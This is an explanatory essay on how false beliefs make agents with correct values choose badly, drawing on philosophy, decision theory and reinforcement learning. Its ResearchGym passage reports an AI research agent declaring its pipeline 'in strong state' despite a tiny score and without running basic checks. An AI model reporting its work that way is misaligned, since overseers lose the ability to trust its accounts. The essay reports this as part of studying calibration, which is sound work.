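# How false beliefs can lead an agent with the right values to choose badly

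## Values, beliefs and what it means to choose badly

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its choices depend on both what it wants and what it believes, and either can be at fault. An agent with good values may still do harm, or fail to get what it wants, because its beliefs are false. The distinction between values and beliefs is an old one in philosophy, and modern decision theory is built on it. It is also useful to people who specify goals for artificial agents, because when an agent misbehaves, they have to find out whether the goal was wrong or the agent misread its situation.

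Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI act on what humans would want if they knew more. It gives a very simple example of a false belief leading to a bad choice. Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of two boxes, A and B, holds one. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B.

Yudkowsky gives four ways to describe what is wrong with Fred's choice of box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably wish he had picked box B. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he named A only because he guessed that it was that box. And he would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact, which box held the diamond. The first two descriptions depend on how Fred feels later, and he might lose box A on the way home and never find out he was wrong. The fourth only requires comparing his actual choice with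 the one he would have made had he known where the diamond was.

A *value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Having the diamond is a value of Fred's (or near enough), but having box A is not, since he wants the box only for what he thinks is inside. A *belief* is what an agent takes to be the case, and a *credence* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes it. Suppose Fred's credence is 0.7 that the diamond is in A and 0.3 that it is in B. Let *utility*, a number for how much an agent values an outcome, be 1 if he gets the diamond and 0 if he gets an empty box. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By Fred's credences, asking for A has an expected utility of 0.7 and asking for B has 0.3, so he asks for A. But the diamond is in B, so by the true probabilities the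 expected utility is 0 for A and 1 for B. Fred chose badly because his credences were inaccurate, even though his values and his arithmetic were fine.

Yudkowsky's fourth description also provides a test. A bad choice is a *belief error* if the same agent would not have made it with true beliefs, and a *value error* if the agent still would have. Fred's choice is a belief error because he would ask for box B if one belief were corrected and his wants stayed the same. How a helper should respond is a separate question, which John Stuart Mill raised with his example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. The options Yudkowsky lists include advising Fred, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and destroying box A with a flamethrower.

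### Hume's fruit and Williams's petrol

The idea that the fault in such cases lies in the belief rather than the desire goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that a passion (his word for both desires and emotions) does not represent anything. He says that a man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. Because passions do not represent the world, they cannot misrepresent it, so only judgements can conflict with truth.

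Hume therefore allows only two senses in which we can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a man mistakes the cat for a burglar and lies awake in fear. Or the person may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end, as Fred does. Even then, Hume adds, it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but once he is convinced that he is mistaken, "my longing ceases". That last remark is a claim about how minds work as well as a point of logic, and it is the bolder part of the argument, because people sometimes go on wanting a thing after their reason for wanting it has gone.

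In the same passage, Hume notoriously remarks that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Someone who had that preference, and who fully and accurately understood what the destruction would involve, would be making no mistake that more information could correct. His only error, if he is making one, is a value error.

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, amends Hume's view using the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams thinks it would be very odd to tell the man that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Yet if he does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain the action in the same way as if the belief were true. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he has one, and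 that if he drinks it he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Williams argues that saying the man does have a reason would treat reasons only as a way to explain behaviour and leave out their connection with what a person could correctly conclude by thinking the matter through.

Williams also notices that we can describe the man as wanting to drink gin or as wanting to drink what is in this bottle. There is nothing wrong with the first desire, and the false belief affects only how he connects it with the bottle. The second desire exists only because of that belief. Neither desire gives him a reason to drink what is in the bottle, but a record of his values should include the first and not the second.

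### Two senses of "choosing badly"

"He chose badly" can mean that his choice made no sense given what he believed, or that another act open to him would have been better given the facts. The petrol drinker, who wanted gin and believed the bottle held it, chose badly only in the second sense. If he had wanted gin, believed the bottle held petrol and drunk from it anyway, and it had turned out to be gin, he would have chosen badly only in the first sense.

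The best choice given the facts can differ from the best choice given the agent's evidence, even when nobody holds a false belief. Frank Jackson gave an example in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes in full. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

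In the encyclopedia's numerical version of the case, a full cure is worth 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, and Jill's credence that B is the cure is 0.5. B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90 (treating its partial relief as certain), so Jill should prescribe A. But A is the one drug she knows is not the best, since whichever of B and C is the cure would do John more good. So a sensible choice given one's beliefs need not be the choice most likely to be best given the facts, and in this case it is certain not to be the best.

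Jill would have to be very confident in a false belief to do something terrible. If her credence that C is the cure is *p*, the expected utility of C is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, which exceeds A's utility of 90 only when *p* is above 0.95. She will therefore still prescribe A if she merely leans towards C, but if she is 97 per cent sure of C and wrong, she will kill her patient despite weighing everything up as she ought to.

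Jackson concluded that ethics needs the belief-relative sense. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard 2018), which is critical of him, quotes his reason, that nothing can guide a person's choice unless it is in some way "present to the agent's mind". Jackson's rule tells people to maximise expected moral utility, ranking outcomes as morality ranks them and taking probabilities from the agent's actual credences. Others prefer the probabilities that the evidence supports. Michael Zimmerman, whose book *Living with Uncertainty* is discussed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, changes the case so that all three standards disagree. Drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence points to C. Unlike Jackson's Jill, Zimmerman's has a false and unreasonable belief.

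Philosophers still disagree about which of these standards deserves the word "ought", but explaining how false beliefs affect choices doesn't require settling that. From here on, a *bad* choice is one that is worse than another available act given the facts, measured by whichever values are under discussion. If the agent's own credences set the standard instead, Fred's request for box A was the best he could make, and his false belief had, by definition, done him no harm. Even people on Jackson's side need a standard based on the facts. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, defends the view that obligations depend on the agent's beliefs, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug that is, on her evidence, almost sure to work and at worst harmless, but that kills the patient. Spelman holds that the doctor broke no obligation, but keeps a separate term, "moral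 bestness", for acts that really are best, which hers was not.

So calling a choice "bad" here doesn't blame the person who made it. The label can be harsh, since Jill's choice of drug A counts as bad, by 10 units, although any competent colleague would have done the same. Nor does a good choice earn credit. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, describes the reverse of Spelman's doctor, someone who believes he is stealing candy from a baby but is in fact stopping it from eating poison. He chose well, though he can still be criticized for meaning to steal.

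A bad choice is also different from bad luck. Where the world contains real chances, the facts that matter are the chances, not the outcome. *Responsibility and False Beliefs* (Vallentyne, 2011) gives the example of someone who correctly foresees that a lottery ticket will raise her chance of winning. If she then loses, she still believed nothing false. In Jackson's drug case, by contrast, which drug is lethal is already settled, so the true probabilities are 1 and 0, and the 0.5 describes only Jill's uncertainty.

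### What "correct" values are correct relative to

To isolate the effects of belief, we can take an agent's values as given. An agent is *value-specified* if someone has stated its values correctly, so that any fault in its choices must come from elsewhere. For a person acting for himself, the statement is correct if it ranks outcomes as he does. For an agent acting on someone else's behalf, it is correct if it ranks outcomes as that other person does. If Fred wants a diamond, a robot that fetches things for him is value-specified if its utility function gives 1 to his having the diamond and 0 to his not having it. Suppose instead that Fred falsely believed the diamond was in box A and told the robot "bring me box A", and the robot's builders entered that as the goal. The robot would not be value-specified, because the statement of Fred's values would include his false belief. The same problem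 arises in Williams's second description of the gin drinker.

On Williams's account, a person's reasons depend on their own "motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation, none of which need be selfish. He considers Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks it very plausible that the family are wrong if nothing in Owen's motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he thought about it. He reasons the same way about a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. He says we should not assume that such indifference always rests on a false belief, but warns that we can seldom know that it does not.

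A "value error" is therefore always an error by someone else's values. A man who would give up the world to avoid a scratched finger chooses well by his own values, though monstrously by everyone else's. Many philosophers reject Williams's view and hold that some values are mistaken whoever has them. They can use the same definitions but replace the agent's values with the ones they consider true.

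### Ignorance, poor reasoning and weakness of will

Of the other ways Fred could end up with the empty box, ignorance is the closest to false belief. If his credence is 0.5 for each box and he says "A" because he has to say something, he is not mistaken about anything. Yudkowsky's telling shifts from ignorance to false belief, since Fred is guessing when he first appears but believes his answer a few pages later. The difference matters because only someone who is aware of his ignorance has a motive to look inside the boxes. In the definition of a belief error, "true beliefs" therefore means true beliefs that replace false ones. Jackson's Jill has no false belief to replace, so what she loses by choosing drug A is due to her ignorance.

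Vallentyne names two ways an agent's picture of an act can fail to match the act. An *unforeseen* outcome is real but unexpected, as when a woman flicks a light switch that, unknown to her, sets off a bomb. An *imaginary* outcome is expected but unreal, as when she flicks the switch to light the room and the switch is broken. Ignorance alone can produce an unforeseen outcome, but an imaginary one requires a false belief. Fred's diamond in box A is imaginary. Williams's drinker has both kinds of outcome, since the gin and tonic is imaginary and the mouthful of petrol is unforeseen.

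An agent can also choose badly because it reasons poorly. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do it. This person isn't missing any facts about ropes or bananas. Yudkowsky therefore separates what we would want if we "knew more" from what we would want if we "thought faster". The border between the two is not sharp, and Hume would have called both failures false judgement, since the rope-builder does misjudge means and ends. As a rough rule, the failure is one of reasoning if the agent already knew everything it needed to reach the right answer.

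People can also choose badly when they know better. Hume observes that people often act knowingly against their interest, and he attributes this to violent passions overpowering calm ones. When the calm passions prevail, he calls it "strength of mind". In a darker example, Yudkowsky's Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. This is a rationalisation, and Fred in fact hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If Steve didn't hurt people, telling Fred so would not save Steve, because Fred is acting out of hatred and not because of that belief.

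Poor reasoning and weakness of will can both remain after every false belief is corrected, so belief errors and value errors cover all bad choices only for an agent that reasons soundly and acts on its conclusions. Weakness of will is also a problem for the test itself. Vallentyne points out that a weak-willed agent who takes what she regards as the second-best option might have taken the best one if she had not also held some false belief. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to skip dessert, wrongly believes that the cake is low in sugar, still thinks she ought to skip it, and eats it. Without the false belief, she would have resisted. By the definition, this is a belief error because correcting the belief would have changed what she did, even though she already knew which choice was better.

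## Working out what a false belief costs

Once we know that a bad choice was a belief error, we can ask how much it cost. Suppose the true probabilities are *p* and the agent believes they are *q*. Let EU(*a*; *p*) be the expected utility of act *a* under *p*, and let *a*(*p*) be the act that maximises it. The agent will choose *a*(*q*), the best act by its own credences. Its *decision loss* is what it gives up by doing so:

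*L*(*p*, *q*) = EU(*a*(*p*); *p*) − EU(*a*(*q*); *p*)

Both terms use the true probabilities, so the loss is never negative. The false belief affects the loss only by changing which act the agent picks. When Fred asks for the empty box, his decision loss is 1 − 0 = 1. If Jill is 97 per cent sure that the lethal drug is the right one and prescribes it, her loss is 100 − (−100) = 200.

### The threshold and the stakes

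A merchant is deciding whether to buy a sealed crate of fruit. A sound crate earns him 10, a spoiled one costs him 30, and walking away earns nothing. If the crate is sound with probability *p*, buying has an expected utility of 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30, so he should buy only if *p* is above 0.75. In fact 70 per cent of the crates are sound and he gets one at random, so the expected utility of buying is 40 × 0.7 − 30 = −2.

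If the merchant believes the probability is 0.74, he walks away and loses nothing. If he believes it is 0.8, he buys and loses 2. If he believes it is 0.99, he still loses 2, although his error is nearly three times as large. Underestimating the probability costs him nothing, because even if he wrongly thought almost every crate was spoiled, he would walk away, as he should.

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) describes any choice between two acts by a cutoff and a number *W* for the stakes. The merchant's cutoff is 0.75 and his *W* is 40, which is the 30 he loses by wrongly buying plus the 10 he misses by wrongly walking away. The loss from a false belief is zero if the belief and the truth lie on the same side of the cutoff. Otherwise it is *W* times the distance from the truth to the cutoff, here 40 × 0.05 = 2. The belief's distance from the cutoff does not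 matter. If only 10 per cent of the crates were sound, believing 0.8 would cost 40 × 0.65 = 26.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI coding agents how likely it was that a finished patch (a proposed change to a program) was correct. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73 per cent when 35 per cent of the patches worked, and agents running on Gemini 3 Pro gave 77 per cent when 22 per cent worked. At the merchant's stakes, a user who relied on these averages would reject GPT's patches and lose nothing, despite the error of 38 percentage points, but would accept Gemini's patches and lose an average of 40 × 0.53 = 21.2 on each.

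There is some evidence that language models apply a cutoff to their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing them to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round strongly predicted whether it abstained in the second. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to resemble its activity on high-confidence questions, and it abstained less. The opposite change made it abstain more. However, they chose the high-confidence questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the change may have acted partly on a tendency to abstain and not only on the model's confidence in its answer.

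The size of an error matters when an agent uses the same belief for many decisions. Suppose the merchant doesn't know which choice he will face, and any cutoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with *W* still 40. His average loss is then 20(*q* − *p*)², which is 0.03 for a belief of 0.74, 0.2 for 0.8 and 1.7 for 0.99. Levinstein shows that giving every cutoff equal weight leads to the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts that squares the distance between a credence and the truth. Different expectations about the cutoffs lead to different measures. Levinstein says that for a homeowner buying insurance, a credence of 0.01 that the house will burn down is very different from 0.0001, but one in a million is practically the same as one in ten million.

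Forecasters often face this problem, because they seldom know how people will use their forecasts. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore measure a forecaster by the payoff people lose by trusting the forecasts, in the decision where that loss is largest. Suppose that events forecast at 40 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time, and events forecast at 60 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. Someone who acts only when the probability is above 50 per cent loses nothing by trusting these forecasts, but someone who acts only above 70 per cent will wrongly hold back when the forecast is 60 per cent. The usual measure of calibration averages the gap between forecasts and frequencies, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that this gives only a loose upper limit on the decision loss.

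### What it is worth to check first

The merchant might be able to open the crate before paying. Decision analysts define the *value of information* as the expected gain from learning something before choosing. If he opens the crate, he will buy it only if it is sound, so at credence *q* he expects to make 10*q*. At 0.99, he expects 9.9 if he opens the crate first and 9.6 if he buys without looking, so he will pay at most 0.3 to look inside.

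The check is actually worth 9 to him. With it he would make 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and without it he buys unseen and loses 2 on average. A merchant who knew the true probability would value the check at 7, because without it he would not buy and would make nothing. The remaining 2 is the decision loss that the check would prevent.

| Merchant's belief | Choice without a check | Decision loss | Value he puts on a check | True value of a check to him |
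|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | walks away | 0 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 0.80 | buys | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.99 | buys | 2 | 0.3 | 9 |

Suppose opening a crate to check it costs 1. The merchants at 0.74 and 0.80 will both pay, and each will average 7 − 1 = 6. The merchant at 0.99 will buy without checking and average −2, so his false belief now costs him 8. A merchant will pay to check only if his credence is between 0.1 and about 0.967. The third merchant's extra confidence made no difference when he could only buy or walk away, but now it stops him from finding out that he is wrong. Unless something else corrects his belief, it will keep costing him an average of 8 per crate.

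A perfect check looks most valuable to someone who is undecided. The merchant would value it most, at 7.5, if his credence were 0.75. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* traces a general result of this kind to Mehrez and Stulman in 1982. Looking harder when undecided is sensible, but it means that a confident agent will skip the check whether or not its confidence is justified.

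*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on machine-learning research, describes an agent that declared "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve on. The agent had made a series of such predictions after changing code or launching jobs, without running basic checks. Agents in these tests often blamed poor results on settings or too little training, and spent their time tuning something that was fundamentally broken.

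Good probabilities help an agent decide when to check, if it can reason with them. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a version of Fred's problem with three boxes and one prize. The model could look inside a box before choosing, but each look reduced the prize to a known fraction of its value. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability exceeds that fraction, and otherwise to look inside the most likely one. If a look left Fred with 0.9 of the diamond's value, he should look if his credence in box A is 0.7, but at 0.95 he would ask for box A without looking and get nothing.

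Qwen followed the best policy in 23 per cent of cases without the probabilities and in 94 per cent with them. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, since nobody can reliably follow a rule about probabilities without knowing them. A more informative result is that Qwen followed the policy in only 20 per cent of cases when it had the probabilities but its step-by-step reasoning was turned off.

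An imperfect check can make things worse, even if it is free. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value when the expectation is calculated from the agent's own credences. Suppose the merchant, whose credence that the crate is sound is 0.74, can tap it, and that a sound crate rings 55 per cent of the time and a spoiled one 50 per cent. A ring raises his credence to 0.758, so he buys. The true probability has risen only from 0.70 to 0.72, still below the cutoff. He now loses 0.65 per crate on average, whereas without the tap he lost nothing. Opening the crate could not mislead him in this way, because he would see whether it was sound, whatever he had believed before.

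### How errors grow over a sequence of choices

An agent that plans ahead relies on its beliefs at every step, so small errors can add up. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, the standard result on how these errors add up is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002.

The lemma concerns an agent that moves between states. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with some probability. It plans with a model that has the same states and actions as the world but slightly wrong probabilities. For every state and every way of acting, the differences between the true and modelled probabilities of the next state, ignoring signs, add up to at most ε. An ε of 0.02 means that the model puts 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place at each step. If the agent is value-specified and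 its model has the rewards right, then for any plan lasting *H* steps, the model's forecast of the total reward is wrong by at most

ε*H*(*H* − 1)/4

The limit grows with roughly the square of the horizon because a mistake at one step can spoil the forecast for all the remaining steps. Errors of up to *r* in each of the model's rewards add only *rH*. For an agent that plans without end but gives each step γ times the weight of the one before, with γ below 1, the limit is γε/(2(1 − γ)²). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as growing with the square of the "effective horizon", 1/(1 − γ).

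Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the highest forecast value, and each forecast is wrong by at most *e*. The forecast may be too low by as much as *e* for the plan that is actually best, and too high by as much as *e* for the chosen plan. The chosen plan can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2*e*.

With ε at 0.02, the original lemma limits the forecast error to 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps and to 49.5 out of 100 over a hundred. Over a thousand steps the limit is 4,995, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 1. They instead track the share of probability that the model still has in the right place, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^*t* after *t* steps. Their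 limits for the same three horizons are 0.44, 36.6 and 900.

Lobel and Parr also show that this limit can't be improved. In their example, the agent earns 1 at every step forever, but its model wrongly includes a small chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing. With ε at 0.02, the agent's model gives a hundred steps a value of 63.4, when they are worth 100. The agent loses nothing from this error, because its actions don't affect what it earns. But if someone offered it 70 to leave at the start, it would accept and lose 30. The lemma limits how large the loss can be, but the actual loss depends on whether the error changes the agent's choice.

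Experiments with learned models support this, though not conclusively. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far ahead a planner looked on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6, even though the planner observed the real state and replanned after every step. Some of the drop may be because longer plans are harder to search through. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models, and the one that best predicted the next step was the worst for reaching distant goals. But the models also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so their accuracy may not explain the difference.

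### Choosing the option that looks best

A planner that compares thousands of plans, like anyone choosing from a long list, is likely to have overestimated the option that looks best, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows how this happens. Suppose two options have equal value and their estimates err independently, each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is too high, and the planner picks an option with a high estimate. Otherwise both are too low. On average, the estimate of the chosen option is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

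The average disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints figures in which it is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates (their typical error) with three equally good options, and 1.54 times with ten. The figures assume independent errors. If all the estimates were too high or too low together, picking the highest would not favour overestimated options.

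Disappointment is different from decision loss. When the options are equally good, the agent gets less than it expected but could not have chosen better. Now suppose three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. It loses at least 1 with each mistake, so its average decision loss is at least 0.27. Its average disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler originally gave as 0.22 and corrected in 2007.

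The curse does more harm when the agent's best choice is to take none of the options. Suppose every crate on offer is worth −2 to the merchant, and his estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 2. If he looks at one crate, there is a 16 per cent chance that it will seem worth buying, and his expected loss is 0.32. If he looks at ten and considers buying only the most promising one, the chance is 82 per cent and the expected loss is 1.64. The loss grows because he has ten chances to make a mistake, even though he judges each crate as well as before.

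Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth before choosing. A merchant who knew that crates like these were usually worth about −2 would doubt an estimate of 1. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior probabilities should come from. If the merchant wrongly believed that such crates were usually worth 5, the same correction would raise his low estimates and he would buy even more crates.

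## Checking whether experience will correct the belief

The long-run harm from a false belief depends on whether acting on it produces evidence against it. For example, a merchant who overestimates the quality of the goods in some crates buys them, opens them and finds out how many are spoiled. If he underestimates the quality, he doesn't buy the crates, so he never looks inside and doesn't discover his mistake.

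### The option nobody tries

Suppose an agent chooses every round between a familiar option worth 5 and one it has never tried. The untried option is worth 8, but the agent believes it is worth 3. It takes the familiar option each time, so it never sees anything that contradicts its belief, and its decision loss is 3 in every round. If it had made the opposite mistake and believed that an option worth 3 was worth 8, it would have tried that option once, lost 2 and gone back to the familiar one.

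An agent that is less than certain may escape the trap. Suppose its credence is 0.1 that the untried option yields 8 and 0.9 that it yields 3. Trying it once has an expected payoff of 3.5, which is 1.5 less than the familiar option's 5. But the try also brings a 0.1 chance of gaining 3 more in every later round, an expected gain of 0.3 per round. One try is therefore worthwhile if more than five rounds remain after it. At a credence of 0.01, more than 65 rounds must remain. An agent can therefore stay trapped if it is nearly sure that the untried option is worse, doesn't look far ahead or has little time left.

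Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent's beliefs match everything it observes and are wrong only about what it doesn't observe. The error that lasts can be optimistic as well as pessimistic. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) studies people who work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they unlearn overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident.

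### When none of the hypotheses is true

More evidence, even if accurate, can worsen the choices of an agent with a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth. The merchant's crates are sound 70 per cent of the time, and he should buy only if the figure is above 75. Suppose he considers only two possibilities, 50 and 80 per cent, and thinks them equally likely. He puts the chance of a sound crate at 65 per cent and rightly doesn't buy. Then he watches other buyers open 100 crates, of which 70 are sound. This result is about 224 times as likely if the rate is 80 per cent as if it is 50, so he becomes almost sure of 80, starts buying, and loses 2 per crate on average.

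The standard measure of how badly a hypothesis fits is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the true probability of each outcome *y* is *P*(*y*) and the hypothesis gives it *Q*(*y*), the divergence is

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln[*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)]

It is zero if the hypothesis has every probability right, and positive otherwise. For the merchant it is 0.028 for the 80 per cent hypothesis and 0.082 for the 50 per cent one. Over *n* observations, the odds for the better-fitting hypothesis typically grow by a factor of about *e* to the power of *n* times the difference between the two hypotheses' values. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule will therefore end up nearly certain of the best-fitting hypothesis they consider, even if it fits badly.

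The merchant learned by watching other people. An agent that learns from its own choices also affects what data it gets, and Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out where this can lead:

1. The agent's behaviour produces data.
2. The agent settles on whichever of its hypotheses fits those data least badly.
3. It does what would be best if that hypothesis were true.
4. This behaviour produces new data, and the process repeats.

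A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a combination of behaviour and belief that this process leaves unchanged. The agent's behaviour is the best available given its belief, and it gives credence only to the hypotheses with the smallest average divergence, where each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it. Actions it never takes get no weight, so an agent that never tries the option worth 8 can also be in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium have to match what the agent observes, whereas in a Berk–Nash equilibrium they only have to fit it as well as any alternative the agent considers.

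In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises each student's first attempt and then watches the second. The two attempts are independent, so good first attempts tend to precede worse second ones whatever she says (regression to the mean). But she believes the second score equals the first plus the effect of her feedback and some noise. If she praises above-average attempts and criticises the rest, the students she praises get worse by an average of 0.8 standard deviations and those she criticises improve by 0.8. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she starts criticising fairly good attempts as well. If misjudging an attempt damages her reputation by twice the attempt's distance from the average, she ends up criticising 81 per cent of attempts, when the best policy is to criticise half.

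A misspecified model can also be harmless. In another of their examples, a taxpayer wrongly thinks that the tax on an extra pound is the same at every income. If he estimates that tax correctly around his own income, he still works as much as he should. If he mistakes his average tax rate for the rate on an extra pound, he works too much, because the average rate is lower in a progressive system.

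### Learning that makes things worse

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes an agent whose one fixed false belief leads it to acquire others. In the opening example, a team member overrates himself, blames his colleagues for disappointing results, and takes more control, which makes the results worse.

Their simplest formula for average output is *a* + *φ* − *L*(*e* − *φ*). For a manager, *a* can be his ability, *φ* the quality of his team, *e* how much he delegates, and *L* the loss from delegating too much or too little to a team of that quality. Suppose his ability and the team's quality are both 0, the loss is half the gap between *e* and *φ*, and he is certain that his ability is 1. He starts with a true belief about his team, so he delegates the right amount (0). He expects an output of 1 but gets 0.

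Since he won't doubt his own ability, he looks for a team quality that would explain the result. He arrives at −0.67, because 1 − 0.67 − 0.33 = 0, where 0.33 is what he now thinks he lost by delegating too much. He cuts delegation to −0.67 and expects an output of 0.33, but gets −0.33. His estimate of the team's quality then falls to −1.11, −1.41, and eventually −2. At that point he expects an output of −1 and gets it, so he has no reason to revise his estimate again.

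Higher stakes make the outcome worse. If the manager overrates himself by 1 and the loss is 0.9 of the gap, his estimate of the team falls to −10 and his output to −9. Underconfidence does much less harm. A manager who thinks his ability is −1 overrates the team at first, but the losses from acting on that belief bring his estimate back down. He ends up losing 0.33 at the lower stakes and 0.47 at the higher ones, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that such a loss never exceeds the amount by which he underrates himself. Overconfidence does no lasting harm if output depends only on effort and the combined ability of the manager and his team, because he then underrates the team by just enough to get the total right.

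By the end, the overconfident manager predicts his average output correctly. Even a statistical test comparing his apparent errors with random noise would find nothing wrong. So an agent may accurately predict the results of its own behaviour and still have false beliefs about what causes them.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the model on 171 people, who took an IQ test and then repeatedly guessed a hidden number between −10 and 10. The feedback depended on the number, the guess and how well the person had done in the test compared with others. The guesses of people who overrated their test performance moved further from the hidden number over time, significantly more than those of people whose feedback didn't depend on their guesses. But the effect was smaller than the model predicts, because some participants revised their opinion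 of themselves. The share with an accurate opinion rose from 7.6 to 25 per cent, although almost 80 per cent of the overconfident stayed overconfident. The effect was also weaker when the feedback depended on someone else's test score, so people seem to hold on to the false belief partly out of pride.

*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) presents a later model, in which the agent has a false belief about his own motives. In its example, a student thinks he cares more about the future than he does, so he goes to more parties than he expected. He remembers going but not why, concludes that parties must be more fun than he had thought, and goes to even more. Suppose he believes he gives future harm 90 per cent of its proper weight but really gives it 70 per cent, and that he relies equally on his general view of parties and his impression of the particular party.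 By the paper's formula, he ends up behaving as if he gave future harm only 50 per cent of its proper weight.

The student eventually predicts his own party-going perfectly, but he will be wrong about how he would respond if his circumstances changed. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this fits data on payday-loan borrowers, who mispredict their response to new incentives. They also note that nobody has explicitly tested whether people can predict their own behaviour well while misunderstanding their motives.

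### An ideal reasoner with a dogmatic prior

The merchant, the instructor and the manager failed to consider the truth. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment. It gives each a prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out these calculations, so AIXI can't be built. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that some priors can keep even this agent on a bad policy forever, although its reward is correct.

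To build such a *dogmatic prior*, choose any computable policy π (a rule for picking actions) and a small number ε. Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. Define another environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that departing from π leads to hell. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, departing has an expected value of at most 0.0099. The agent will therefore stick to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so those observations can't change the parts' relative probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another version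 of the proof, which pairs every environment with a more probable one that differs only in punishing departures.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third digit right. AIXI with this prior will keep getting a third of the digits right, although guessing by coin toss would get about half right.

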